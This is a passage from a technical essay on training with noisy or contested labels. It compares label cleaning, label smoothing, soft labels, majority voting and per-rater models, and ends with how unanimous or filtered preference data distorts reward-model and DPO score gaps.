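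Wrong labels on common kinds do more damage in total, but they are easier to fix. Liu proves these results only for the two adjustment methods and conjectures that deletion has a similar problem. When a kind appears only once, though, deleting that example leaves the model with nothing to learn the kind from. Liu suggests collecting several more labels for rare examples instead of dropping them, which would also show whether the three-wheeler is really a truck.

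The same problem affects contested labels. A model trained on everyone's labels would mostly learn the majority's view, so all three detectors would tend to flag the dissenter's labels in the ten-comment example.

### What wrong labels do in new conditions

The best argument for cleaning is that wrong labels can do more harm in deployment than ordinary tests reveal. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate on changed inputs. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that label noise can reverse this relationship. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, using images in which the digit's colour gave a hint about the label. They flipped some of the labels, trained the networks until they fitted every label, and then tested them on correctly labelled images with a weaker colour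 hint. The networks that did better on familiar images also did better on the changed ones when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on the changed ones when many were wrong.

The researchers found the same reversal with satellite photographs in which the region was correlated with the label. They trained more than 400 models in various configurations with a label noise rate of 50 percent. Among models that had fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under changed conditions, whereas the two rose together when the labels were correct.

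To fit a wrong label, a network needs something that distinguishes that image from the correctly labelled images around it, such as a detail in the background. Relying on such details does little harm while they stay the same, but a change of conditions can turn them against the model. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and picks a class by the sign of the total. If the shift affects only irrelevant features and certain conditions hold, an item with a positive total has at least this chance of switching to the wrong class:

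1 − e<sup>−Γ</sup>, where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)<sup>2</sup> / (2σ<sup>2</sup>M<sup>2</sup>)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest weights it gives them. γ is the average push of the shift against those weights, σ is the variability of that push, and C is the highest total on ordinary data. Suppose every irrelevant weight is 0.1, γ and σ are both 1, and C is 5. The chance of an error is then at least 57 percent with 60 irrelevant features and over 99 percent with 80.

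In the researchers' simulations with label noise, larger training sets improved ordinary accuracy but reduced accuracy after the shift. At a fixed error rate, a larger set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier used more irrelevant features to memorise them.

These experiments compare noisy labels with correct ones, so they show what perfect cleaning could achieve, but no real detector is perfect. A noise rate of 50 percent is also far higher than in most hand-labelled datasets. There are also remedies other than deletion. When the researchers stopped training early or otherwise kept the satellite models from fitting every label, the two kinds of accuracy rose together again, though less closely than with correct labels.

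Wrong labels can also make it harder to recognise images that belong to none of the model's classes, which matters if a system should hand unfamiliar cases to a person. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 ways of detecting such images on 396 trained classifiers. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50 percent. For CIFAR-10 they used the human labels from Wei and colleagues. A method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set scored 93.6 percent with correct labels and 90.1 percent with labels chosen by majority vote, about 9 percent of which were wrong. With the worst human label for each image, about 40 percent of which were wrong, it scored 86.3 percent. A method that measures the distance to the nearest class fell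 further at the lower noise rate, from 96.1 to 87.9 percent.

However, wrong labels didn't always do harm. On Clothing1M, a set of photographs from shopping websites with 38 percent wrong labels, the nearest-neighbour method scored about the same with noisy labels as with correct ones. With noisy labels, the class-distance method improved from 87.1 to 91.0 percent, while a third method fell from 89.0 to 83.1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared noisy and correct labels for the same images. Deleting suspect examples would leave fewer images, so it could help less than correcting their labels.

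### Deleting examples by their effect on the worst group

A developer can also estimate how each example affects the model, regardless of whether its label looks wrong. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used this approach to raise accuracy for the group on which a model performed worst. In one task, the model judged whether a face was old or young. Old men and young women were over-represented in the training data, so a model could do well by using gender as a clue to age, but it then failed on old women and young men.

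The method treats the model's performance on a test image z as a sum of contributions from the training examples:

performance on z ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> τ<sub>i</sub>(z)

A negative τ<sub>i</sub>(z) means that training example i makes the model worse on z. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so the researchers estimate the contributions from the gradients of 100 models, each trained on half the data. They average the contributions over each group in a small validation set, then combine the groups, giving more weight to those with higher losses:

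A<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>g</sub> e<sup>loss(g)</sup> τ<sub>i</sub>(g) / Σ<sub>g</sub> e<sup>loss(g)</sup>

Finally, they delete every example with a negative A<sub>i</sub> and retrain. Accuracy for the worst group rose on all four of their tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | After D3M |
|---|---|---|
| Old or young face | 56.7% | 75.6% |
| Blond hair or not | 45.9% | 90.0% |
| Land bird or water bird | 57.9% | 87.2% |
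| Relation between two sentences | 67.2% | 76.0% |

On the age task, deleting data until all groups were the same size reached only 68.5 percent, although it removed 2.4 times as many examples as D3M.

This is good evidence that careful deletion can improve robustness, but the examples that D3M deletes may be correctly labelled. A correctly labelled photograph of a young woman could have a negative score because it strengthens the link between gender and age. A rare photograph of an old woman would probably have a positive score and stay, even if the other detectors flagged its label as wrong. The main drawback is that someone has to choose the groups and label them in the validation set. Jain and colleagues also tested a version that infers the groups automatically. It did about as well on ages and sentences but worse on hair and birds, where it reached 83.8 and 81.0 percent.

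### When deletion removed useful data

A large recent test of label cleaning had the opposite result. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, used data on 870,514 Android apps. The task is to predict which apps Google will remove for breaking its rules, but the labels record only whether an app had disappeared by a later date. A harmless game withdrawn by its developer is therefore labeled "removed", and a spam app that Google hasn't yet caught is labeled "stable".

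The researchers used three detectors. One looks for apps that are unusual among those with the same label, and another looks for apps whose nearest neighbours mostly have the opposite label. The third resembles confident learning without the thresholds. It trains a simple classifier on four-fifths of the data and flags any app in the remaining fifth whose label differs from the prediction. Across the whole dataset, the third detector flagged 264,694 apps, but only 7,598 were flagged by all three.

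Only the flagged apps in the training data could be deleted, so the numbers in the next table are smaller. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a removed app as riskier than a stable one. The AUC was 0.7927 before any deletion.

| Detector | Training apps deleted | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual features | 30,430 | −0.0018 |
| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | −0.0048 |
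| Classifier disagrees | 185,451 | −0.0232 |
| All three agree | 5,288 | −0.0003 |

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues attribute the losses partly to the amount of data deleted. But the classifier deleted only 14 percent more apps than the neighbour method and caused almost five times the loss. A likely reason is that the classifier was a logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary between the classes. It flags any app that doesn't fit that boundary, including many with correct labels that a more flexible model could learn from.

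The researchers trained a model on only the apps that all three detectors had flagged, and it reached an AUC of 0.25, far worse than guessing. They read this as evidence of systematic label errors, but the detectors had picked those apps because their labels contradicted the usual pattern, so a model trained on them would learn the opposite pattern even if every label were correct. A check against two malware scanners is better evidence of wrong labels. By the strictest standard, the removed apps that both scanners confirmed as malicious included flagged apps at only 0.43 times the expected rate. Many of the flagged removed apps may therefore be harmless ones that their developers withdrew.

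So the detectors probably did find real errors, but deleting them didn't help. The apps that all three flagged were under 1 percent of the data, too few to make much difference. In a separate test, reversing their labels instead of deleting them changed the AUC by only −0.0006. The test labels contain the same kinds of error, so the study could also have missed some benefit. The researchers didn't test for statistical significance, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The detectors were also not the three described at the start of this section.

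### A filter that deletes easy examples

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found that filtering lowered accuracy under attack on all three of their tasks, which were natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, and recognising handwritten digits. This result is sometimes relevant to arguments against cleaning. For each task, they deleted 90 percent of the training data. They tested resistance to attack by making small changes to the inputs, such as swapping letters or replacing words in the language tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after filtering.

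| Task | Familiar data | Other datasets | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 89.6 → 62.6 | 61.7 → 65.8 | 79.7 → 64.3 |
| Question answering | 63.8 → 49.6 | 32.9 → 21.4 | 59.5 → 47.4 |
| Digits | 98.4 → 95.3 | 46.0 → 33.7 | Lower under all ten attacks |

The filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on small parts of the data and deletes the examples that they predict most easily. It doesn't look for wrong labels. The idea is that a model can often get easy examples right by a shortcut, such as a telltale word, so deleting them should force it to learn the task properly. For question answering, the researchers adapted the method by having models answer without seeing the question, and kept the 10 percent of examples on which those models did worst.

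Label cleaning deletes examples whose labels a model fails to predict, whereas AFLite deletes those whose labels are easy to predict. AFLite could therefore increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and the simple classifiers fail to predict any of them. After AFLite deletes the 900 easiest examples, wrong labels make up 30 percent of the data instead of 3 percent. Gokhale and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened, but the possibility makes their results weak evidence about the effects of removing wrong labels.

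In their tests on altered inputs, the filtered models for language inference and question answering scored lower than the unfiltered ones mainly because they were less accurate to begin with. The alterations themselves reduced their accuracy less. On language inference, the unfiltered model was about 10 points less accurate on the altered sentences than on familiar data, while the filtered model's accuracy didn't drop. On question answering, the unfiltered model lost about 4 points and the filtered one about 2.

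The AFLite study is better evidence that deleting large numbers of easy examples is risky. Filtering helped on other datasets only for language inference, and most of that gain came from a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap between the two sentences. On digits, random subsets of the same size gave better accuracy on other datasets than AFLite's subsets, so the loss came partly from which examples the filter deleted.

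### Cleaning each group separately

Using one model to judge the labels for every group causes some of the damage to minorities. Li and colleagues proposed DeCoLe, a version of confident learning that trains a separate model and sets separate thresholds for each group. These are groups of items, such as posts about young people and posts about old people, rather than groups of raters as in NUTMEG.

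Li and colleagues first tested it on 10,000 artificial examples, 70 percent in a majority group and 30 percent in a minority. A positive label could represent a person who deserves a job offer, and the features that predicted a positive label were quite different in the two groups. The researchers mislabelled 40 percent of the minority's positives as negative, 20 percent of the majority's negatives as positive, and 5 percent of the remaining examples.

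Ordinary confident learning fitted one model to everyone, and the majority's pattern dominated it. The method then deleted many minority examples with correct positive labels because they didn't fit that pattern. Among the minority's remaining true positives, a larger share had a negative label than if the researchers had deleted examples at random. DeCoLe found more of the errors in both groups, and a larger share of the examples it deleted were mislabeled.

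Li and colleagues also tried DeCoLe on hate speech aimed at young adults and at seniors. They compared simple yes-or-no labels with a more careful measure built from eight questions, and treated that measure as the truth. DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, and about the same share of its deletions were correct. But they didn't train a final model on the cleaned data, so it is unclear how much a model would gain.

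DeCoLe also requires knowing which group each item belongs to. The model for a small group has few examples to learn from, so its predictions could be unreliable. The rare-example problem also remains within each group, since a separate model for trucks from one country would still treat the only three-wheeler as an outlier.

### Adding noise instead of deleting examples

Developers can also limit the harm from wrong labels by adding noise of their own, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual labels. One simple method keeps every example but gives each a new random weight on every pass through the data. In Pleiss and colleagues' comparison, this cut the test error on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent random errors from 43.3 to 22.8 percent, a much smaller reduction than deletion by the AUM score achieved. But when the errors were consistent, with 40 percent of each class carrying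 the next class's label, random weights did better than deletion, with an error of 34.8 percent against 41.3. Random weights don't depend on a detector finding the errors, which helps when they are hard to find.

Noise in the inputs can help too. On the digit task, Gokhale and colleagues trained a network on extra images that an algorithm had altered to make them difficult. Accuracy on other datasets rose from 46.0 to 53.2 percent, and this network resisted attacks better than any other they tested. On the two language tasks, random edits such as swapping words for synonyms improved accuracy on altered text by one point or less. These gains show that varied inputs can be useful, not that wrong labels are harmless, since the alterations are meant to leave the right answer unchanged.

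Label smoothing adds uncertainty to the labels by taking a small share a of the target away from the recorded label and spreading it evenly over all the classes. With two classes and a = 0.1, the target becomes 0.95 for the recorded label and 0.05 for the other. On average, this has the same effect on the training loss as replacing a tenth of the labels with randomly chosen classes. Unlike a soft label, the smoothed target doesn't reflect how many raters disagreed.

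Liu compared label smoothing with loss correction, one of the two methods that adjust the loss for wrong labels. Smoothing makes the model less confident in its answers, so it does worse than loss correction when most of the labels on a given kind of example are right, and better when most are wrong. Smoothing would keep the photograph of the three-wheeled truck in the training set. If the photograph's single label is right, the model would lose a little confidence, and if it is wrong, smoothing would limit the damage.

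## Keeping every rater's label or taking the majority

Unlike label smoothing, the votes of several raters can show which items are doubtful. A developer can train on all the votes or only on each item's majority label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out mathematically when each choice produces the better model.

### All labels against majority labels in theory

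Suppose m raters each sort the same n items into two classes. In the theory, every item x has a score s = θ · x, which is a weighted sum of its features. The sign of s gives the right answer, and its size shows how clear the item is. In the simplest version, a rater answers correctly with this probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−|s|</sup>)

This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, so a score of 0.85 again gives 70 percent, and 2.2 gives 90 percent. All raters share the same weights θ, and one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another rater's mistake on it more likely.

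Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of estimating θ. Both use logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the labels most probable, but one uses all n × m labels and the other uses only the n majority labels. The relative sizes of the weights determine which side of the boundary each item falls on, and therefore the model's accuracy. Their overall size determines the model's confidence, and therefore its calibration. Doubling every weight leaves the predicted labels unchanged but raises a 70 percent probability to 84 percent.

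The table shows the effect of adding raters, assuming many items and normally distributed features. "Boundary error" is the variance of the estimated boundary around the true one.

| | All labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rater model right: boundary error | Shrinks like 1/m | Shrinks like 1/√m |
| Rater model right: size of weights | Correct | Too large, by a factor that grows like √m |
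| Rater model wrong: boundary error | Stops shrinking | Shrinks like 1/√m |
| Rater model wrong: size of weights | Off by a roughly fixed factor | Too large, by a factor that grows like √m |

If the formula for the raters is right, going from one rater to 16 cuts the boundary error to a sixteenth when all labels are kept, but only to roughly a quarter with majority labels. If the formula is wrong, adding raters eventually stops helping when all labels are kept but continues to help with majority labels.

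### Nine raters who are right 70 percent of the time

The calibration result follows from how voting works. Suppose nine independent raters each have a 70 percent chance of answering correctly on a certain kind of item. The majority is correct when at least five of them are:

P(majority correct) = Σ<sub>k=5</sub><sup>9</sup> C(9, k) × 0.7<sup>k</sup> × 0.3<sup>9−k</sup> ≈ 0.90

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of nine. About 90 percent of the majority labels for such items are correct, so a model trained on them learns to give the correct answer a probability of 90 percent, although a single rater still chooses it only 70 percent of the time. The model would learn 78 percent with three raters and 98 percent with 25, so hiring more raters makes the calibration worse.

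Ninety percent is the right forecast of what another panel of nine would decide, but not of what the next person will say, so it is a mistake if the model is meant to anticipate how individual users will react.

A developer who no longer has the individual votes may not be able to correct the figure. Cheng and colleagues prove that different combinations of rater reliability and panel size can produce exactly the same majority labels. For example, majority labels from nine raters who are each right 70 percent of the time look like labels from one rater who is right 90 percent of the time. To recover the original rate, the developer would need to know the number of raters and how their accuracy depends on the item.

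Majority labels also slow learning, because an item helps locate the boundary only if its label could have been different. Individual raters are unsure about a fairly wide band of items. A large panel of m raters is unsure only about items very close to the boundary, in a band whose width shrinks like 1/√m. Outside that band, the majority vote on an item would nearly always come out the same way, so its label adds little information about where the boundary is.

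Majority labels do almost as well as all labels when most items are close to a coin toss, because voting removes a lot of noise. The gap widens as items get clearer. In the extreme case, a straight line separates the majority labels almost perfectly, which makes logistic regression unstable, and adding raters then makes the estimate worse.

### When the majority is the safer choice

The advantage of using all labels depends on having the right formula for how raters behave. The formula above assumes that raters almost never miss an obvious item. But if raters sometimes click without looking, their accuracy might level off at 90 percent however obvious the item is. For the method that uses all labels, the boundary error then has two parts:

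boundary error ∝ (mismatch + rater noise / m) / n

The mismatch is the average squared gap between the probabilities the formula predicts and the real ones. More raters reduce the noise, but only more items reduce the mismatch, because the whole panel departs from the formula in the same way on any given item.

Majority voting needs a weaker assumption, roughly that raters are more often right than wrong on every item. With enough raters, the vote is then right on all but the closest items, whatever the exact probabilities are. Cheng and colleagues say this may justify heavy cleaning when developers can't model how the labels arose. They say developers can also get both benefits by estimating the raters' accuracy curve from the data and then refitting the model with all the labels. If the estimate is good enough, the error again shrinks like 1/m.

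The theory assumes that raters can differ in reliability but all draw the boundary in the same place. The dissenter in the ten-comment example draws it somewhere else, so the proof that majority voting is robust doesn't apply to groups with different values. In such cases majority voting produces the larger group's boundary, and adding raters from the same pool only makes that outcome more certain.

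### Tests on photographs

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues ran the best-known early test of soft labels in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image, to create CIFAR-10H. They kept disagreements but removed 14 of the 2,571 participants for failing checks with obvious images. They then trained eight kinds of network on these images, once with the official labels and once with soft labels.

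Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on other CIFAR-10 images. On a harder test, which included animals such as ibexes under "deer" and zebras under "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. The gains were small, but larger where the images differed more from the training images. Networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Peterson and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial attacks. They compared soft labels with the dataset's official labels, not with majority votes from the same 51 people, so the results don't isolate the effect of voting.

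Cheng and colleagues directly compared using all raters' labels with using only the majority label. On the full CIFAR-10H dataset they saw little difference, because the raters were unanimous on more than 80 percent of the images. So they turned to the 441 images on which at most 90 percent of raters agreed. On these images, both methods improved with more raters, but the all-label method improved more.

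The result was similar on 108 photographs of two lookalike blue birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, with 39 labels each. Using all labels gave better calibration and fewer classification errors. The researchers counted an error whenever the model's answer differed from an individual rater's label, so better calibration alone could not reduce the error count.

In a third test, neural networks served as the raters on CIFAR-10. Using every label beat majority voting, Dawid–Skene and another method of estimating the true labels. However, the researchers had generated the labels with the same formula that the winning method assumed, so the test shows what that method can do when its model of the raters is right.

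### Fourteen training methods compared

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. They tested 14 training methods on six text datasets on hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny, moral sentiment, legal problems and natural language inference. They used language models with roughly 100 million parameters and, for the English datasets, also a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. Some methods were elaborate, such as weighting items by how often their raters agreed with the majority, or training directly on the scores used for testing.

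Two of the simplest methods did best. One treats each rater's label as a separate training example, and the other uses soft labels. Each clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and score.

The two methods are nearly the same mathematically. If seven raters prefer response A and three prefer B, the average loss over the ten separate labels is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

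where p is the model's probability for A. This is also the soft-label loss, and it is lowest at p = 0.7. The difference is that separate labels reach the model one at a time, so each training step pulls it towards a single rater's answer.

Separate labels did better than soft labels with the larger model on two of the datasets. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found no significant difference between the two when training used the full spread of raters' answers. Both had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority vote. With only a few raters per item, methods that supplied one label at a time did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. A soft label built from three votes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it is a rough estimate of what a larger group would say. The drawback of separate labels is that a dataset with 100 raters per item becomes 100 times larger.

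### Do the gains depend on the score?

Many of these scores reward a model for matching the spread of human answers. This favors a model trained on that spread, so a better score needn't mean better answers. We can test this with the results of Kurniawan and colleagues, which list every case where the two simple methods failed to beat majority labels. In the table, "hard" scores measure only the model's chosen answers, while "soft" scores compare its probabilities with the raters' votes.

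| Type of score | Separate labels beat majority | Soft labels beat majority |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, all models | 49 of 52 | 50 of 52 |
| Hard scores, small models | 12 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Hard scores, Llama 3 | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The objection is largely right for the larger model, because its advantage on hard scores is close to chance. The small models keep most of their advantage. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the small models, which might explain part of the gap. Many of the combinations also share data.

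In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) compared soft and majority labels on natural language inference, using 3,113 items with 100 raters each. Kohli also tried five strengths of label smoothing to test whether soft labels help only by making a model less confident. The smoothing column gives the best result on each measure.

| Measure | Majority labels | Label smoothing | Soft labels |
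|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority (higher is better) | 76.9% | 77.5% | 77.8% |
| Calibration error against the majority (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence from the raters' votes (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.175 | 0.136 |
| Correlation of model uncertainty with human disagreement (higher is better) | 0.487 | 0.489 | 0.643 |

The difference in accuracy between soft and majority labels wasn't statistically significant. Which of them gives better calibration depends on whether the model is tested against the raters' split or their majority answer. When raters split 62, 25 and 13 percent, a model that gives the leading answer a probability of 62 percent matches the raters exactly. A test against majority labels treats the leading answer as correct, so it counts that model as underconfident. The bias in scoring can therefore also favour majority labels.

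The last row is the best evidence that models learn something useful from soft labels. No model was trained directly on that measure, and no amount of smoothing improved it much. Heavy smoothing matched the votes slightly better than soft labels did on the most contested third of items, but far worse on the clearest third. The conclusions held when Kohli trained on the answers of 80 raters and tested against the other 20.

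*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) found the same pattern in recorded speech. Soft labels raised the hard score only from 0.731 to 0.736, but they cut the KL divergence between predictions and listeners' votes from 1.223 to 0.510.

Some studies did find gains in ordinary accuracy. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict a single label and, as a second task, the spread of raters' answers. They scored only the single label, against a reference that wasn't the raters' majority vote. When networks learned to tag parts of speech in tweets from majority labels, adding the second task raised accuracy on a separate test set from 77.8 to 79.2 percent. In matching words to their stems, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 77.5 percent, although F1 fell by a point.

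Soft labels are probably more likely to improve accuracy when the data is ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the benefit of relabelling images of digits from the further benefit of using soft labels, which appeared larger on the more ambiguous of two datasets. Which model looked best also depended on the test labels. On the contested images in that dataset, models trained on the original artificial labels scored about 28 percent higher when tested on labels of the same kind.

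Another way to avoid the scoring problem is to ask people which output is better. Kurniawan and colleagues showed 18 practising lawyers descriptions of real legal problems, each with two models' estimates of which areas of law applied. The researchers used the lawyers' roughly 1,200 comparisons to rank 13 training methods. With the small model, soft labels came fifth, separate labels sixth and majority labels eighth. With Llama 3, soft labels came first, majority labels fourth and separate labels eighth. The ranking covers only one dataset, and the researchers advise caution, but it suggests that the benefit of soft labels isn't just a product of the scoring formulas.

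There is strong evidence that keeping every rater's label improves calibration, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is mixed. Training on majority labels may do little harm if a filter only has to predict the majority's verdict. It could do more harm if the filter should send contested comments to a human moderator, because the filter then has to predict which comments people would disagree about.

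Learning how raters disagree takes more than the three to five raters per item that most language datasets have. Kohli found that about ten raters per item gave most of the improvement in KL divergence, but the correlation with human disagreement kept improving until there were 20 to 50.

### Leaving out contested items

Dropping contested items could make a model even more confident than voting does, because no doubtful cases remain in the training data. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, studied a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a model, which were kept only if other people agreed on the label. A model trained only on this data was about as accurate as one trained on ordinary data but more overconfident, especially on ambiguous items.

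The filter may not have caused the extra overconfidence. The filtered dataset was also much smaller than the ordinary ones and contained different kinds of sentences, and its writers may have avoided ambiguous examples in the first place. The extra overconfidence disappeared when Li and Michael trained on filtered and ordinary data together, so a filtered dataset may do little harm as part of a larger mix.

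### Contested toxic comments

In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained a model on aggregated labels from three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to the aggregated label, averaged over training. Confidence was lower on posts that divided the raters, and its correlation with the share of raters who agreed was between 0.37 and 0.45.

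This is consistent with the nine-rater example, where majority labels made the model too confident, because a model can be less sure about contested posts than about clear ones and still be too sure about both. Suppose five people judge each post. If each has a 60 percent chance of calling a post offensive, the majority will call it offensive 68 percent of the time. If each has a 95 percent chance, the majority will do so more than 99 percent of the time. A model trained on the majority labels would learn these higher rates instead of the single-rater rates of 60 and 95 percent.

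On these datasets, a label-cleaning method that looks for low confidence would therefore tend to flag the posts that people disagree about.

### Models of individual raters

Anand and colleagues also trained a model called DisCo, which takes a post and a rater's identity and predicts how that rater would label the post. Unlike a soft label, DisCo preserves information about who disagreed. In the ten-comment example, a soft label would record only that a small share of raters found the coded insults offensive, while a model of individual raters could learn that the same person flags them every time.

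The researchers looked at posts where the first model had given the aggregated label a probability below 50 percent. On those posts, DisCo assigned higher confidence to the minority's labels than to the majority's. When the researchers read examples where its confidence in a minority label was very high, the minority usually seemed to be right. One message that used an anti-gay slur and told its target to burn in hell had the aggregated label "supportive".

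These examples show that aggregation can discard the better label, but not how often it does. The researchers had selected posts on which one model had low confidence in the majority label, so it isn't surprising that a second model trained on the same posts did too. Across all posts, DisCo was more confident in majority labels.

DisCo also needs many labels from each person. In the dataset where raters had labelled an average of 17 posts each, it confidently learned more than one view on only about 12 percent of the contested posts. It did so more often in the other two datasets, where raters had labelled an average of 64 and 479 posts. Its F1 score matched the ordinary model's on one dataset (0.78), was slightly lower on another (0.78 against 0.80) and higher on the third (0.75 against 0.68). The two models predict different things, so these scores aren't strictly comparable.

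Such a model has no rater identity to look up for a new user. It can predict every known rater's answer and average them. Kurniawan and colleagues tested two versions of this, and both ranked behind separate and soft labels overall. A plain average also weights each view by how common it was among the raters, so a lone dissenter would still count for little. If the developer has kept the raters' identities, the model can instead give more weight to raters who resemble the people it will serve.

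## What repeated and conflicting comparisons tell a reward model

A standard reward model gives each response one score for everybody. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores corresponds to the share of people who would choose the higher-scoring response, so the scores can reflect roughly how many people dissented, though not who they were. Deleting dissenting labels or merging repeated ones can therefore change the gap a great deal.

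### The score gap in the ten-rater example

Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B, and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>) be the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater chooses A. With seven votes for A and three for B, training minimises this loss:

L(d) = −7 log σ(d) − 3 log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is 10σ(d) − 7. It is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so e<sup>d</sup> = 7/3 and d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A wider gap would fit the seven votes better, but the three dissents so much worse that the total loss would rise.

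If the developer deletes the three dissents, the slope becomes −7(1 − σ(d)). This is negative for every d, so widening the gap always reduces the loss, and no finite gap minimizes it. The table shows the average loss per label.

| Gap | Predicted share choosing A | Loss with all ten labels | Loss with only the seven for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 | 0.357 |
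| 3 | 95% | 0.949 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.507 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 3.000 | 0.00005 |

Replacing the ten votes with a single majority label has the same effect as deleting the dissenting votes. Keeping one record for each side has the opposite effect, because it makes the best-fitting reward gap zero.

The ratio of votes sets the size of the estimated gap, and more votes make the estimate more certain. Seventy votes against thirty would also give 0.85, but the standard error would be about 0.22 instead of 0.69. With ten votes, the true gap could plausibly be from −0.5 to 2.2, so B might be the more popular response.

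A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to many thousands of prompts, so what it learns about one pair affects its scores for others. This lets it learn how strong a preference is even when each pair has only one label. If 70 percent of people prefer concise answers, the concise answer will win about 70 percent of similar pairs, and the network can learn the right gap between the two scores from the whole set. But if a developer removes the labels that go against the general pattern, the concise answer will win nearly all the remaining pairs, as if nearly everyone preferred it.

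### Why unanimous preferences cancel the penalty in DPO

In DPO, the score gap is d = βΔ. Here Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards A and away from B, compared with the frozen copy:

Δ = log [π(A) / π(B)] − log [π<sub>ref</sub>(A) / π<sub>ref</sub>(B)]

With all ten labels, the best Δ is 0.85/β. This multiplies the chatbot's odds of writing A instead of B by 7/3 if β is 1, and by about 4,800 if β is 0.1. A chatbot trained on a seven-to-three split therefore won't necessarily write A seven times out of ten, because β determines how far it moves in response to the score gap set by the split.

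RLHF with a separate reward model leads to the same relationship. It rewards high scores but charges a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets the size of that penalty. The best trade-off between the two satisfies

π(B) / π(A) = [π<sub>ref</sub>(B) / π<sub>ref</sub>(A)] × e<sup>−d/β</sup>

A larger β normally keeps the chatbot closer to where it started. But Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this stops working when preferences are unanimous. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry gap is infinite, and dividing it by a larger β still gives infinity. The right-hand side is then zero, so the best chatbot never writes B, however large β is. This holds even if everyone thinks A is only slightly better, because the formula treats complete agreement as infinitely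 strong preference.

A few raters will often all agree even when the wider population is divided. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer A, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. A single rater can't show any disagreement, three randomly chosen raters will all pick A about 51 percent of the time, and five will do so about 33 percent of the time.

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, note that most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per pair. They prove that if no response appears in more than one pair, and the model can adjust every response's probability independently, minimising the DPO loss drives every gap between preferred and rejected responses to infinity. Any model then minimises the loss if it never writes the rejected responses and gives the preferred ones some probability, however small.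 Such a model could almost always write responses that no rater saw.

Real training stops before any gap becomes infinite. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) models this by assuming that training effectively ends for a pair once its gradient falls below a tolerance t. For a pair with one label, the gradient has size β(1 − σ(βΔ)), so training stops when the predicted preference reaches 1 − t/β. In experiments with a model of about four billion parameters, Kruzhilov estimated t at roughly 0.0006. With β at 0.01, the rule would stop training at a predicted preference of about 94 percent, which is well short of certainty but too high if the true share is 80 percent. The stopping point also depends on the training settings, not on anything the raters did.

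Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem, because developers usually restrain the reward model during training and its scores stay finite. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) caution in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that reward models can overfit in the same way because they use the same loss.

### What other losses do to the gap

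Researchers have proposed several changes to the loss to handle noisy or overconfident labels. The next table compares the best value of βΔ under each, treating the pair in isolation and assuming a 10 percent error rate where a method needs one.

| Method | Seven to three | Ten to zero | Assumption about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | Infinite | Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model |
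| IPO | 0.20 | 0.50 | None about how vote shares relate to scores |
| Label smoothing | 0.66 | 2.20 | Any label has the same chance of being wrong |
| Robust DPO | 1.10 | Infinite | Raters' labels flip at random, at a known rate |
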